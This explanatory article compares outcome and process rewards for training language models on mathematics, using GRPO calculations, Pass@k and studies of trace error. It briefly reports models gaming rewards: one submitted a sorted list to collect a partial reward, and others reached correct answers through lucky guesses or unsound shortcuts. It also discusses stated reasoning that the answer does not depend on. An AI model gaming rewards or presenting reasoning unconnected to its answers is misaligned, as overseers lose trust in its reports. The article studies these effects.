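# Do final-answer rewards teach language models the right mathematical concepts? Outcome and process reward compared

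## How models are trained on mathematics problems, and what counts as learning a concept

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. After this pretraining, the model can write solutions to many mathematics problems, though unreliably. They then commonly improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics, the score usually depends only on whether the final answer is correct.

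Training with final-answer rewards does raise accuracy. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a pretrained model this way, without worked solutions to imitate. The accuracy of the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. Researchers disagree about what such a model learns. Critics, including Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) in *CORE*, argue that a reward for the answer is too coarse to show which concept a solution needs. In their view, the model gets better at pattern reuse, which means applying a familiar solution template, or recalling an answer, because of surface features of the problem.

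### From eight attempts to one update

Consider the problem of finding r² + s², where r and s are the roots of x² − 6x + 4 = 0. The answer is 28. For answer-only training, the data need to contain only the problem and this answer.

The training program gives the problem to the model and asks for the final answer in a marked place, usually a box. The model picks each token with some randomness, so repeated runs produce different solutions. Each complete solution is called a rollout. Suppose the program samples eight rollouts. It extracts the boxed answer from each one and gives a reward of 1 if the answer matches 28 and 0 otherwise. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the same rule. This is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. The program can reject a correct answer if the model writes it in a form that the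 program does not recognise. Bista (2026) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that systems often combine exact matching with symbolic simplification for this reason.

The program must now turn eight rewards into a change to the model. A widely used algorithm for this is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It compares the rollouts on one problem with each other and gives each an advantage:

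Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where rᵢ is the reward of rollout i. Say that two of the eight rollouts reach 28. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73. Each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. Some implementations, including the one in Koyluoglu (2026), *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, use the sample standard deviation, which gives +1.62 and −0.54 and changes only the scale.

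*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the formula simplifies when rewards are right-or-wrong. A correct rollout gets an advantage equal to the square root of the ratio of wrong to correct rollouts in its group, here √(6/2). A lone success among sixteen attempts gets 3.87, and a success in an evenly split group gets 1. Nothing else about the rollout affects its advantage, so a lucky guess gets as much as a careful derivation in the same group.

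The update then adjusts the network's parameters to make tokens more likely if their rollout had a positive advantage and less likely if it had a negative one, with a stronger effect the further the advantage is from zero. Under an outcome reward, GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token of a rollout. The line that solved the problem gets +1.73, but so does an unnecessary remark or an error that didn't affect the answer. Correct opening lines get −0.58 if the rollout went wrong at the end. Training can still reinforce useful steps if they appear more often in correct rollouts than in wrong ones, but this depends on a statistical difference over many rollouts.

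GRPO also limits how much one update can change the model, and it usually penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy. The next step uses new problems and rollouts from the updated model. Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 rollouts per problem.

When all eight rollouts are right, or all eight are wrong, the group provides no training signal. Every reward equals the mean, so the standard deviation is zero and the formula is undefined. Standard implementations then set the advantages to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the probability that a group of G rollouts is all right or all wrong is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a problem that the model solves once in a hundred tries, about 92% of groups of eight are uniform in this way. Koyluoglu ran Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 37,970 mathematics problems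 before any of this training, and on 51.4% of them it got either none or all of its eight attempts right. *DAPO* (2025) samples extra problems and discards the uniform groups. This keeps those groups from diluting the update, but it cannot create a signal on problems the model never solves. If the model never successfully uses a concept on a problem that requires it, training on that problem does not reinforce the concept.

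Answer-only training is reinforcement learning in which the outcome reward is the only reward for solving the problem. Papers usually call it RLVR, for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek-R1-Zero counts as answer-only training. Its developers also rewarded it for putting its reasoning and answer between the proper tags, but that reward has no bearing on the mathematics.

### What each reward pays for

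The usual alternative is a process reward, which is any reward based on the written reasoning, alone or together with the answer. It comes in three forms. A step reward scores each step of a solution separately. Whole-solution grading gives one score to the complete reasoning. A concept reward gives credit when the solution correctly uses a named definition or theorem.

In the roots problem, the natural concept is Vieta's formulas: the roots r and s of x² + bx + c = 0 add up to −b and multiply to c. Since r² + s² = (r + s)² − 2rs, we can find the answer without finding either root. Here is how four possible solutions would fare if Vieta's formulas were the concept named in the concept reward.

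| Solution | Outcome reward | Step reward | Whole-solution grading | Concept reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r + s = 6; rs = 4; 36 − 8 = 28 | 1 | all three steps correct | full marks | paid |
| r + s = −6; rs = 4; 36 − 8 = 28 | 1 | error in the first step | reduced marks | not paid |
| Roots 3 ± √5; squares 14 ± 6√5; sum 28 | 1 | all three steps correct | full marks | not paid |
| r + s = 6; rs = 4; 36 − 8 = 26 | 0 | error in the last step | reduced marks | paid |

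The solution with r + s = −6 is a false positive because it reaches a correct final answer through unsound reasoning. It uses Vieta's formulas incorrectly, but squaring −6 removes the sign error. If this solution and the fully correct one were the only two successes in the group of eight, both would get +1.73. The solution that ends in 26 reflects a better understanding of the problem but would get −0.58.

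A step reward requires a human or automated judge and a rule for scoring the steps after a mistake. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked human annotators to mark the first major mistake in a solution, then labelled every step before it correct and the mistake and all later steps incorrect. Under this rule, the sign-error solution would score zero out of three. Because human labels are expensive, developers often train a model, called a process reward model, to score the steps of a solution.

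Step scores also let credit vary within a rollout. In the step-reward version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and all later ones. Suppose the three steps of the solution ending in 26 had normalised scores of +1, +1 and −1. Tokens in the first step would then have an advantage of +1, tokens in the second 0, and tokens in the third −1. The outcome reward gives all of them the same negative advantage.

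Whole-solution grading depends on the marking scheme. A lenient grader would take little off for the slip in the last subtraction, while a strict one might give zero to any solution with an error. The concept reward gives nothing to the solution by the quadratic formula, although that solution is valid throughout, because the reward's designer wanted solutions to use Vieta's formulas. It also rewards the solution that ends in 26, at least in the version that Gao and colleagues tried on linear algebra, where the reward did not depend on the final answer.

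### Pass@k

Most of the experiments report accuracy, and many report it as Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled solutions has the correct answer. Pass@1 is accuracy on a single try. If a model solves a given problem with probability p, its expected Pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 0.01, expected Pass@1 is 1% and expected Pass@256 is about 92%.

Drawing exactly k samples gives a noisy estimate of Pass@k, so evaluators usually draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and calculate the probability that k samples chosen at random from the n include at least one correct one. This probability is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For the eight rollouts above, of which two were correct, Pass@1 is 25% and Pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%.

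Zhou (2026) explains in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that training can make a model more reliable on a single try while it loses rare correct solutions that it used to find over many tries. Researchers therefore use Pass@k at large k to measure which problems a model can solve at all. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) treats a problem as within a model's potential scope if any of the k samples is correct.

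That reading needs some care because Pass@k checks only final answers, so false positives, such as lucky guesses, get full credit. Wang and colleagues sorted 7,399 problems from a common training set by the form of their answers, and about a quarter had whole-number answers between −10 and 10. A random guess in that range has a 1 in 21 chance of being right, and 64 such guesses would include the right answer about 96% of the time.

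### Four meanings of learning a concept

Someone who claims that a model has learned the right concept may mean that it chooses the right concept, writes valid steps, gives an answer that depends on those steps, or still succeeds when the problem's surface details change. Each claim needs a different test.

Choosing the concept means seeing that the roots problem calls for Vieta's formulas. To test for this, a reader checks the solutions for that concept. Gao and colleagues counted a solution only if it explicitly mentioned the concept and used it correctly. Their criterion therefore covers all of concept use, both choosing the definition or theorem a problem calls for and applying it correctly. It misses solutions that rely on Vieta's formulas without naming them, and it works poorly for problems with several equally good methods.

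To determine whether the steps are valid, someone has to check them one at a time. Uesato and colleagues report a trace error rate, the share of problems with a correct final answer whose solution contains at least one incorrect step according to human annotators. Researchers now often use another language model to check the steps. *C2-Faith* (2026), a benchmark for such judges, instructs the model to decide whether a step is a direct logical consequence of the steps before it. Any result that relies on a judge includes the judge's mistakes.

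Reading a solution cannot show whether the answer depends on it, because a model that had memorised the answer 28 could still write a correct derivation that played no part in producing the number. Experimenters therefore alter the reasoning and measure the effect on the answer. *LIFT* (2025) measures how far the log-probability of the answer drops when a step and everything after it are removed. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) takes solutions with correct answers, corrupts a step, and removes the steps after it.

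*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses a sharper version, in which each change to the reasoning has a known target answer. In the roots problem, one could change r + s = 6 to r + s = 8 and let the model continue. If the answer depends on that line, it should become 64 − 8 = 56. If it stays 28, the result is harder to interpret, since the model may have ignored the line or noticed the error and corrected it.

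Success under a changed surface is the easiest of the four to measure, because the experimenter only needs new problems and their answers. But the result depends heavily on what the experimenter changes. Suppose a model has learned the template "square the middle coefficient and subtract twice the last one". It will get the right answer for x² − 10x + 3 = 0 (100 − 6 = 94). If the experimenter instead rewrites the original equation as 2x² − 12x + 8 = 0, which has the same roots, the template gives 144 − 16 = 128, but the correct answer is still 28.

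The MATH-Perturb benchmark includes both sorts of change. It pairs difficult competition problems with a simple variation, which the original method still solves, and a hard variation, which needs a different method. In *SHAPE of Thinking* (2026), the model Qwen3-8B solved 94.0% of the simple variations and 84.0% of the hard ones. The hard variations may simply be more difficult, so the ten-point gap is not enough to conclude that the model was reusing patterns. In the same experiment, the mix of problem-solving heuristics in the model's solutions shifted more on the hard variations than on the simple ones, so the model was not just repeating its old approach.

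A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. The sign-error solution uses the right concept but contains an invalid step, whereas the quadratic-formula solution is valid throughout but never uses that concept. The model that memorised 28 passes both tests that rely on reading the solution, but may fail when the coefficients change. Robust answers do not guarantee sound steps either. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) reports that models that had learned to write down their intermediate results only at long intervals gave final answers that were more robust to perturbations. The accuracy of their derivations did not show the same pattern, which the paper explains by saying that these models had fallen back on pattern recognition.

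## Why a right-or-wrong reward may fail to single out a concept

Gao and colleagues argue that answer-only training does little to teach concept use, because one score at the end of a solution does not specify which concept to use, where in the argument to use it, or how it supports the later steps. In the roots problem, a reward of 1 does not show that Vieta's formulas were the useful idea, or that the last subtraction needs both the sum and the product of the roots.

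Their argument also depends on the claim that large collections of exercises can often be solved from surface regularities such as formats, keywords and familiar sequences of steps. If a template built on these regularities works on nearly every training problem, a model that relies on it loses almost no reward.

A right-or-wrong reward clearly cannot single out a concept from one rollout. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used more than five million rollouts, enough for even a coarse score to favour using the concept if solutions that use it are correct more often than those that don't. The disagreement is mainly about whether this condition holds.

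### When outcome rewards favour sound reasoning

The strongest reply to the coarseness argument is a theorem by Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They divide the rollouts on a problem by whether the reasoning is sound, meaning logically accurate and complete. Sound reasoning reaches the right answer with probability a, and unsound reasoning with probability b. If a is greater than b, the average advantage under GRPO is positive for sound solutions and negative for unsound ones. Training should then make sound reasoning more common, even though the reward depends only on the answer.

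The proof is short. Let p be the share of rollouts with sound reasoning. The average reward is

μ = pa + (1 − p)b

In a large group, the mean reward is close to μ. The standard deviation is close to σ = √(μ(1 − μ)), because every reward is 0 or 1. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so the expected advantages are

sound reasoning: (a − μ)/σ = (1 − p)(a − b)/σ

unsound reasoning: (b − μ)/σ = −p(a − b)/σ

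When a exceeds b and the group contains both kinds of solution, the upper expression is positive and the lower one negative.

Wen and colleagues call the condition a > b "logical coherence" and justify it by saying that pretraining on very large corpora gives models strong logical priors. This is plausible but still an assumption, and they acknowledge that it can fail. A bias from pretraining may happen to produce the right answer, and training would then reinforce that bias.

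The theorem also requires a large group with both right and wrong answers, but real groups are often small. With eight rollouts and a p of one quarter, about one group in ten contains no sound solution. The analysis uses a simplified update without GRPO's limits on how far the model can move, and it covers only the problems in the training set. Wen and colleagues say that it does not guarantee sound reasoning on new problems, although they interpret their measurements on such problems as support.

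Wen and colleagues also conclude that p rises steadily during training, but the signs of the two advantages are not enough to show this. All solutions come from the same network parameters, so an update that makes a sound solution more likely may do the same for a similar flawed one. The values of a and b also change during training. Wen and colleagues expect b to fall as spurious correlations weaken, but it could rise instead, because an outcome reward favours flawed solutions that reach the right answer over those that don't.

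Here is an example of how that could go wrong. Suppose that 25% of rollouts use sound reasoning and reach the right answer 90% of the time. Another 15% use a flawed shortcut that always works on the training problems, and the remaining 60% are flawed in other ways and reach the right answer 12.5% of the time. Across all flawed solutions, b averages 0.3, so the theorem applies and sound reasoning has an expected advantage of +0.90. But the shortcut has a larger one, +1.11. As the other flawed solutions become rare, the shortcut comes to account for most of those that remain. Eventually b rises above 0.9, and training then works against sound reasoning.

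A model can reach high accuracy with unsound reasoning. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) reports that training with an outcome reward raised the share of correct answers on a set of hard logic problems from 46.0% to 91.31%, but that the reasoning still often contained invalid steps.

### Concept against template

The proof does not depend on what "sound" means, so it works for any division of the rollouts into two kinds. Wen and colleagues use this to explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew longer during training, replacing "correct" and "incorrect" reasoning with "long" and "short".

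The following application of the theorem to concepts is not theirs. Let a now be the probability that a solution using the right concept reaches the right answer, and b the probability that a solution using a familiar template does. Suppose a quarter of the rollouts use the concept and the rest use the template. The success rates in the table are illustrative.

| Success with concept (a) | Success with template (b) | Mean reward | Expected advantage of concept | Expected advantage of template | Effect of training |
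|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.45 | +0.90 | −0.30 | Concept use grows |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | No average push either way |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.91 | −0.40 | +0.13 | Concept use shrinks |

When the template usually fails, the outcome reward teaches the model the concept, even though it checks only the final answer. When the template and the concept work equally well, individual rollouts still receive positive and negative advantages, but on average these favor neither approach. The model may still drift toward one of them by chance.

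The case with a = 0.8 and b = 0.95 is the most worrying for a developer. The concept succeeds less often here only because it is harder to carry out, perhaps because it needs more algebra and the model sometimes makes mistakes. If the success rates stay as they are, training gradually removes the concept. Accuracy on the training problems rises in the meantime, so a developer can't see the loss in the usual training curve. The harm appears only later, on problems where the template fails.

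The coarseness argument and the theorem are therefore compatible. An outcome reward favours whichever method works more often, and Gao and colleagues in effect claim that on ordinary exercises the template works about as often as the concept, or more often. This is an empirical claim about a and b, which both depend on the problems the developer chooses.

### How the choice of problems changes the result

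Wang and colleagues similarly split the probability of a right answer into success through reasoning and success by any other route. The simplest way to raise b is to make the answer easy to guess. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random pick is right a quarter of the time, so guessing alone would produce four correct answers on average in a group of 16 rollouts.

Guessing matters much less when the model has to produce the answer itself. Wang and colleagues sorted a training set of competition problems called MATH and classed 55.95% of them as having answers from a bounded set. Even on these, a blind guess is rarely right. The chance is 1 in 21 for small whole numbers, which is one of the higher rates, and an estimated 0.5% for other whole numbers up to 100 in size. It reaches 20% only for a few dozen problems whose answers come from a short list. Weighted by the number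 of problems of each type, these rates imply that blind guessing would succeed on only about 1.5% of the whole set. Models probably guess better than that, since some answers are more common than others. Still, a template that works on most of the problems seems a much more serious rival to the concept than guessing.

In the roots problem, a few well-chosen equations can change which method the reward favours. The template that squares the middle coefficient and subtracts twice the last one is shorter than a full derivation and leaves less room for error. When the coefficient of x² is 1, the template's success rate b could well be 0.95, against a success rate a of 0.8 for the concept. If b is 0 on equations with a different leading coefficient and a is still 0.8, the expected advantages there are +1.5 for the concept and −0.5 for the template. That is a gap of 2.0 in favour of the concept,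 compared with 0.53 in favour of the template when the leading coefficient is 1. About one such problem in five would then be enough for the reward to favour the concept on average.

This calculation assumes the model chooses between the two methods in the same way on both kinds of equation. It might instead learn to check the leading coefficient and use the template only where it works, which would be reasonable.

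A developer can also lower b by asking for a different answer to the same problem. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two tasks in which each problem has exactly one best solution. In activity scheduling, the model must pick as many non-overlapping activities as possible from a timetable. In the longest increasing subsequence task, it must pick as many rising values as possible from a list without changing their order. At first, the reward depended only on the number of items in the solution.

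On scheduling, the model also got better at naming the right activities. Its most common choice among 256 samples was exactly right on about 34% of test problems, up from 0.4% before training. On the subsequence task, the model stopped writing out its reasoning after a few updates and just gave answers. Its most common answer for the length was right more often than before training, but its most common answer for the subsequence itself was exactly right on only about 8% of test problems. When Alam and Rastogi rewarded the exact subsequence instead of its length, this rose to about 42%. The new reward is still an outcome reward, but the model can no longer earn it by estimating the length.

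Alam and Rastogi conclude that the model trained on lengths was using heuristics. They show that simple features of the list, such as its longest rising run, predict the model's answers well after training (R² of 0.74) and not at all before. This evidence is weaker than it looks because some of the features come from patience sorting, a correct algorithm for the task, so the answers of a model that solved the problems properly would also be predictable. The model's failure to name the subsequence is more convincing evidence of heuristics. The size of the answer set can't explain why the two tasks came out differently, since in both the answer is a whole number no greater than 16.

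Simply using harder problems may not be enough, because "high reward does not identify a unique algorithm", as Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) put it in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*. In their task, the input lists the links of two separate chains and a starting point, and the model has to find the end of the chain containing that point. The efficient method is to follow the links forward one at a time, but a long back-and-forth walk along the same chain also reaches the end and can earn almost full reward.

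They prove that training with an outcome reward nevertheless settles on the efficient method if enough training problems start near the end of a chain. If all the problems start far from the end, the model stays practically unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with the length of the chain. The explanation resembles the one for the case where a equals b. An untrained model that starts far away almost always makes a wild jump at some point, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end. A slight tendency to step forward therefore adds almost nothing to its reward unless it starts close to the end.

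The proof is for a very simple one-layer network that already has a weak preference for stepping forward, so it may not carry over to large models. But it agreed with a test in which Ran-Milo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of arithmetic equations whose variables depend on each other. On new problems of complexity 15, the model reached 52.9% accuracy after training only on problems of that complexity, 96.2% after training on a mixture from 1 to 15, and 91.6% after training on a mixture that stopped at 10. In a version where the variables formed a single chain, a language model labelled 98 of 100 correct solutions as tracing the chain backwards and then calculating the values forwards.

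### How much data each kind of feedback needs

A separate question is whether feedback on every step would let a model learn from less data. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) compare two versions of a fixed set of recorded attempts: a process version with a reward for each step, and an outcome version with only the total reward for each attempt. They prove that the outcome version is no harder to learn from, except for a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps.

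Their method starts by fitting a model of the step rewards, chosen so that its predictions for each attempt add up to the recorded total. It then fills in the missing step rewards and runs an ordinary learning algorithm. With n attempts of H steps each, the error in predicting a policy's expected total reward is at most of the order of

H^(3/2) × √(C log(|R|/δ) / n)

A policy is a rule for choosing the next step. Getting the error below ε takes on the order of H³ C log(|R|/δ) / ε² attempts, where |R| is the number of candidate reward models and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails.

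The coverage condition requires that C not be too large. C is the largest ratio between how often a policy under consideration takes some action in some situation and how often the policy that produced the data does. Suppose that each attempt has 20 steps with two options at each, and that the policy that produced the data flipped a coin every time. A new policy that always takes the first option produces a sequence that the coin flips would produce about once in a million attempts. But C is only 2 if the situation at each step does not depend on earlier choices. Earlier analyses often needed the data to cover whole attempts, which is far more demanding.

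For language models, much of this benefit may disappear. When a model writes token by token, the situation at each step is the whole text so far. Jia and colleagues note in their analysis of training on preferences that covering every situation then essentially means covering every complete attempt. In the example, C would rise back to about a million. The standard guarantees for process data depend on the same C, so they would be weak too.

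Even when C is small, the result does not determine which of two equally successful methods a model learns, because the guarantee covers only expected reward. If the concept and the template reach the right answer equally often, a policy that uses either one satisfies the guarantee equally well.

The theorem's setting also differs from mathematics training. In the theorem, the outcome reward is the sum of the step rewards, so both kinds of data measure the same thing at different levels of detail. In mathematics the two can conflict, as they do for the roots solution with the sign error, and collecting more final answers does not remove the conflict.

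The theorem covers only data collected in advance. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study a learner that generates its own attempts, as language models do in GRPO. They find a similar near-equivalence under a related coverage condition, but they also construct an exception. In a family of two-step problems whose rewards depend on d unknown parameters, the number of attempts needed grows roughly as d² with step rewards but exponentially in d with only outcome rewards. It is unclear how often mathematics problems resemble this family.

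### Valid steps and the right concept

Rewarding the reasoning would help with some of these problems, but often more than one concept is right. The roots problem can be solved with Vieta's formulas, with the quadratic formula, or by noting that each root satisfies x² = 6x − 4 and adding the two equations to get r² + s² = 6(r + s) − 8 = 28. An outcome reward treats these methods alike unless the model carries out one of them more reliably. This seems a fault only if training comes to favor a method that fails on problems the developer cares about.

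A reward for valid steps does not single out a concept either. For example, a model might be asked to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The natural concept to use is inclusion–exclusion, which means subtracting the multiples of each number and then adding back those subtracted twice. This gives 100 − 50 − 20 + 10 = 40. The model could also write out all hundred numbers, check each one and count the 40 that qualify. Every line of this solution is valid, so it would receive the full step reward, and full marks from a whole-solution grader who checks only correctness, but no concept reward for inclusion–exclusion.

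If the 100 were 10,000, the list would probably exceed the model's length limit, but inclusion–exclusion would still take one line, so even an outcome reward would favour the concept.

Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, studied a similar choice experimentally. They showed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the code of a function on strings of digits and asked for several inputs that produce a given output. The model could work backwards through the function (derivation) or try out whole strings (enumeration), and both can lead to a correct answer. After answer-only training, the model used derivation on 85% of problems with new functions of familiar difficulty, and about 90% of its answers were correct. On three harder sets of problems, it used derivation less than half the time. Accuracy on the hardest set was 6%, and in most failures, the model enumerated until it ran out of tokens.

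Pang and Wang then mixed in an equal number of problems whose functions have exactly one input for each output. These were no closer to the harder test problems, which asked for several inputs. Accuracy at the familiar difficulty stayed about the same, but on the harder problems the use of derivation nearly doubled and accuracy rose considerably. Both runs used an outcome reward. A reward for valid steps might not have achieved this, because enumeration is also valid. A language model sorted the solutions into two broad classes, so the exact shares deserve less weight than the size of the change.

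Some step rewards are even less able to single out a concept. Developers sometimes score a step by how much it raises the chance of reaching the right answer, which they estimate by letting a model finish the solution many times. Jia and colleagues prove that, if these scores are exact, the best policy under them is also best under the outcome reward. Such scores may speed up learning, but they don't reward a concept more than a template that succeeds equally often.

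A concept reward can make training favour the concept. In the case with a = 0.8 and b = 0.95, suppose that every solution using the concept does so correctly and earns the bonus of 0.4 that Gao and colleagues tried. The average reward for the concept rises from 0.8 to 1.2, against 0.95 for the template, so training now favours the concept. However, an equally good alternative, like the quadratic formula in the roots problem, then earns a lower reward than the concept.

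Rewarding one part of a method without the answer is also risky. The standard solution to the scheduling task begins by sorting the activities by finishing time. When Alam and Rastogi rewarded only a correct sort, accuracy fell to nearly zero because the model submitted the sorted list as its final answer. Combining this reward with rewards for the answer and the exact schedule restored accuracy, though the model still sorted no better on test problems. Gao and colleagues added their bonus to the outcome reward, which gives some protection against this kind of collapse.

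## Grade-school word problems: direct comparisons from 2022 and 2026

In November 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind published the first comprehensive comparison of outcome and process feedback on problems written in ordinary language. They used GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Each problem takes two to eight steps of adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing, and comes with a human-written solution.

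### How DeepMind set up the comparison

Uesato and colleagues used a base model with 70 billion parameters and started its training in one of two ways. In the few-shot start, they gave the model five worked examples in its prompt and no other human reasoning. In the imitation start, they first trained it to reproduce the human solutions in the training set. They count imitation as process feedback because it guides every step, although it involves no reward.

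Final-answer training then ran in rounds. The model wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, a program discarded those with wrong answers, and the model trained on solutions that remained. This method is cruder than GRPO because it drops wrong solutions without directly making them less likely.

Other runs used a reward model, a second language model that scores a solution after each step. An outcome-trained reward model learned to predict whether the final answer would be right, without human judgement of the steps. A process reward model learned from human labels of the steps. The main model trained on solutions selected by the outcome-trained reward model or on individual steps selected by the process reward model. By the definitions used here, both reward models give a process reward, because their scores depend on the written steps.

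At test time, the main model again wrote 96 solutions, and the reward model chose which one to submit (reranking). Runs without a reward model used a majority vote to pick the answer, then submitted a random solution that reached it.

Human annotators used the reference solution to mark the first major mistake, defined as a step that states something incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. Of 91 candidates, 21 qualified as annotators, and they labelled 1,560 solutions, far fewer than in later collections such as PRM800K. The process reward model started as a copy of the outcome-trained one, so the two are more alike than a reader might expect from their names.

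To measure trace error, two people checked each of 200 solutions with correct answers per model. The trace errors below are averaged across the two raters. The last column gives the share of solutions in which both raters found an error, then the share in which at least one did.

| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error | Both raters – either rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
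| Few-shot start, final-answer training | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% | 7.9–31.7% |
| Imitation only | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% | 4.8–18.0% |
| Imitation, then final-answer training | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% | 4.6–19.6% |
| Few-shot start, final-answer training | Outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% | 2.1–22.8% |
| Imitation only | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% | 0.6–8.3% |
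| Imitation, then final-answer training | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% | 0.5–6.9% |
| Few-shot start, training on outcome-trained reward model | Outcome-trained reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% | 2.6–8.4% |
| Imitation, then training on outcome-trained reward model | Outcome-trained reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% | 0.0–6.8% |
| Imitation, then training on process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% | 0.5–7.1% |

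### Similar answers, different steps

Without a reward model, final-answer training from the few-shot start got 23.5% of answers wrong, close to imitation's 22.3%. It also took much less human effort, since it needed one to four tokens of human-written text per problem instead of hundreds. But its trace error was 19.8%, against 11.4% for imitation. Multiplying the rates of right answers and sound steps shows that final-answer training produced both on roughly 61% of all problems, and imitation on roughly 69%.

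The 19.8% trace error shows only that the steps ended up less sound than those of a model trained on human solutions. Uesato and colleagues did not measure the few-shot model's trace error before training, so we don't know whether final-answer training made the steps better or worse.

Reranking improved both measures. With it, final-answer training from the few-shot start had a trace error of 12.4%, which Uesato and colleagues report as the lowest for any model trained directly on final answers. Models that started from imitation and then trained on a reward model had trace errors of 3.8% with the process-trained version and 3.4% with the outcome-trained version. The researchers conclude that low trace error requires either process feedback or a reward model that emulates it.

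That last statement doesn't fit the paper's own table, in which final-answer training after imitation, with reranking, reached a trace error of 3.7%, no worse than training on the process reward model. The outcome reward can't take full credit for this result, because the model had first learned from human solutions and a reward model then picked each submission from 96 candidates. Imitation and reranking alone already gave 4.4%. With majority voting, final-answer training after imitation moved trace error from 11.4% to 12.1%, which is not a significant change. Final-answer training seems to have roughly preserved the quality of the steps the model had learned through imitation. The few-shot start is therefore the better test of what a model learns from an outcome reward alone.

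The ratings are also noisier than they appear from the averages. The raters agreed on 87% of solutions, but most solutions were sound, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.34. In the run with 12.4% trace error, both raters found a mistake in 2.1% of solutions, or about four in 200. For the model trained on the process reward model, they both found one in about one solution in 200. Counting only mistakes that both raters found, the few-shot model trained on the outcome-trained reward model did slightly worse (2.6%) than the one trained on final answers. The gap between 3.4% and 3.8% is less than one solution in 200.

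Some of the errors are also minor. Uesato and colleagues print five random solutions from the few-shot model with final-answer training, all rejected by annotators. They consider one of the five correct; in that one, the annotator had objected to a blank line. In another, the model calculates how much water a leaking boat takes on. It writes 80 × 0.2 = 1.6, states that the boat had taken on 1.6 litres, and then gives the correct final answer of 16. The method is right, but the answer doesn't follow from the line before it.

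### Why a reward model trained on answers learned to check steps

The models trained with the outcome-trained reward model had low trace error, which is surprising at first because that reward model learned only from final answers. Uesato and colleagues compared the reward model's predictions with labels for 913 steps. The predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time.

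The way outcome labels treat early steps is probably part of the explanation. The solution to the roots problem that ends in 26 begins correctly with r + s = 6, but outcome labelling marks all three of its steps as incorrect because the final answer is wrong. A reward model given only the first step has no evidence of the later mistake, so it should predict success if most solutions that start this way succeed. That prediction agrees with the human label for the step but contradicts the outcome label.

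This explanation is incomplete, because the same pattern appeared when Uesato and colleagues looked only at the last step, where the two kinds of label differ only for false positives. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a language model can learn to recognise a faulty step more easily than it can work out the answer. Since a faulty step in a word problem usually leads to a wrong answer, checking the steps would then be a good way to predict the outcome.

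Cobbe and colleagues, whose method Uesato and colleagues followed, found that such a reward model still worked well when it was much smaller than the model whose solutions it ranked. They thought the reward model might often rely on fairly coarse heuristics.

Either way, the effect depends on false positives being rare, and Uesato and colleagues warn that it may not carry over to other domains. It may not even hold for harder mathematics. In *ProcessBench* (2024), a benchmark of solutions with human-labelled errors, 32.2% of the correct-answer solutions to OlympiadBench problems contained a wrong step, as did 51.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, another collection of competition problems. A reward model trained on final answers to such problems would often learn to approve faulty reasoning.

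Better reasoning steps on GSM8K also didn't lead to better answers on unfamiliar problems. Uesato and colleagues tested their models on 633 pre-algebra problems from the MATH dataset without further training. Every model got between 63% and 68% of the problems wrong, with no clear trend by type of feedback.

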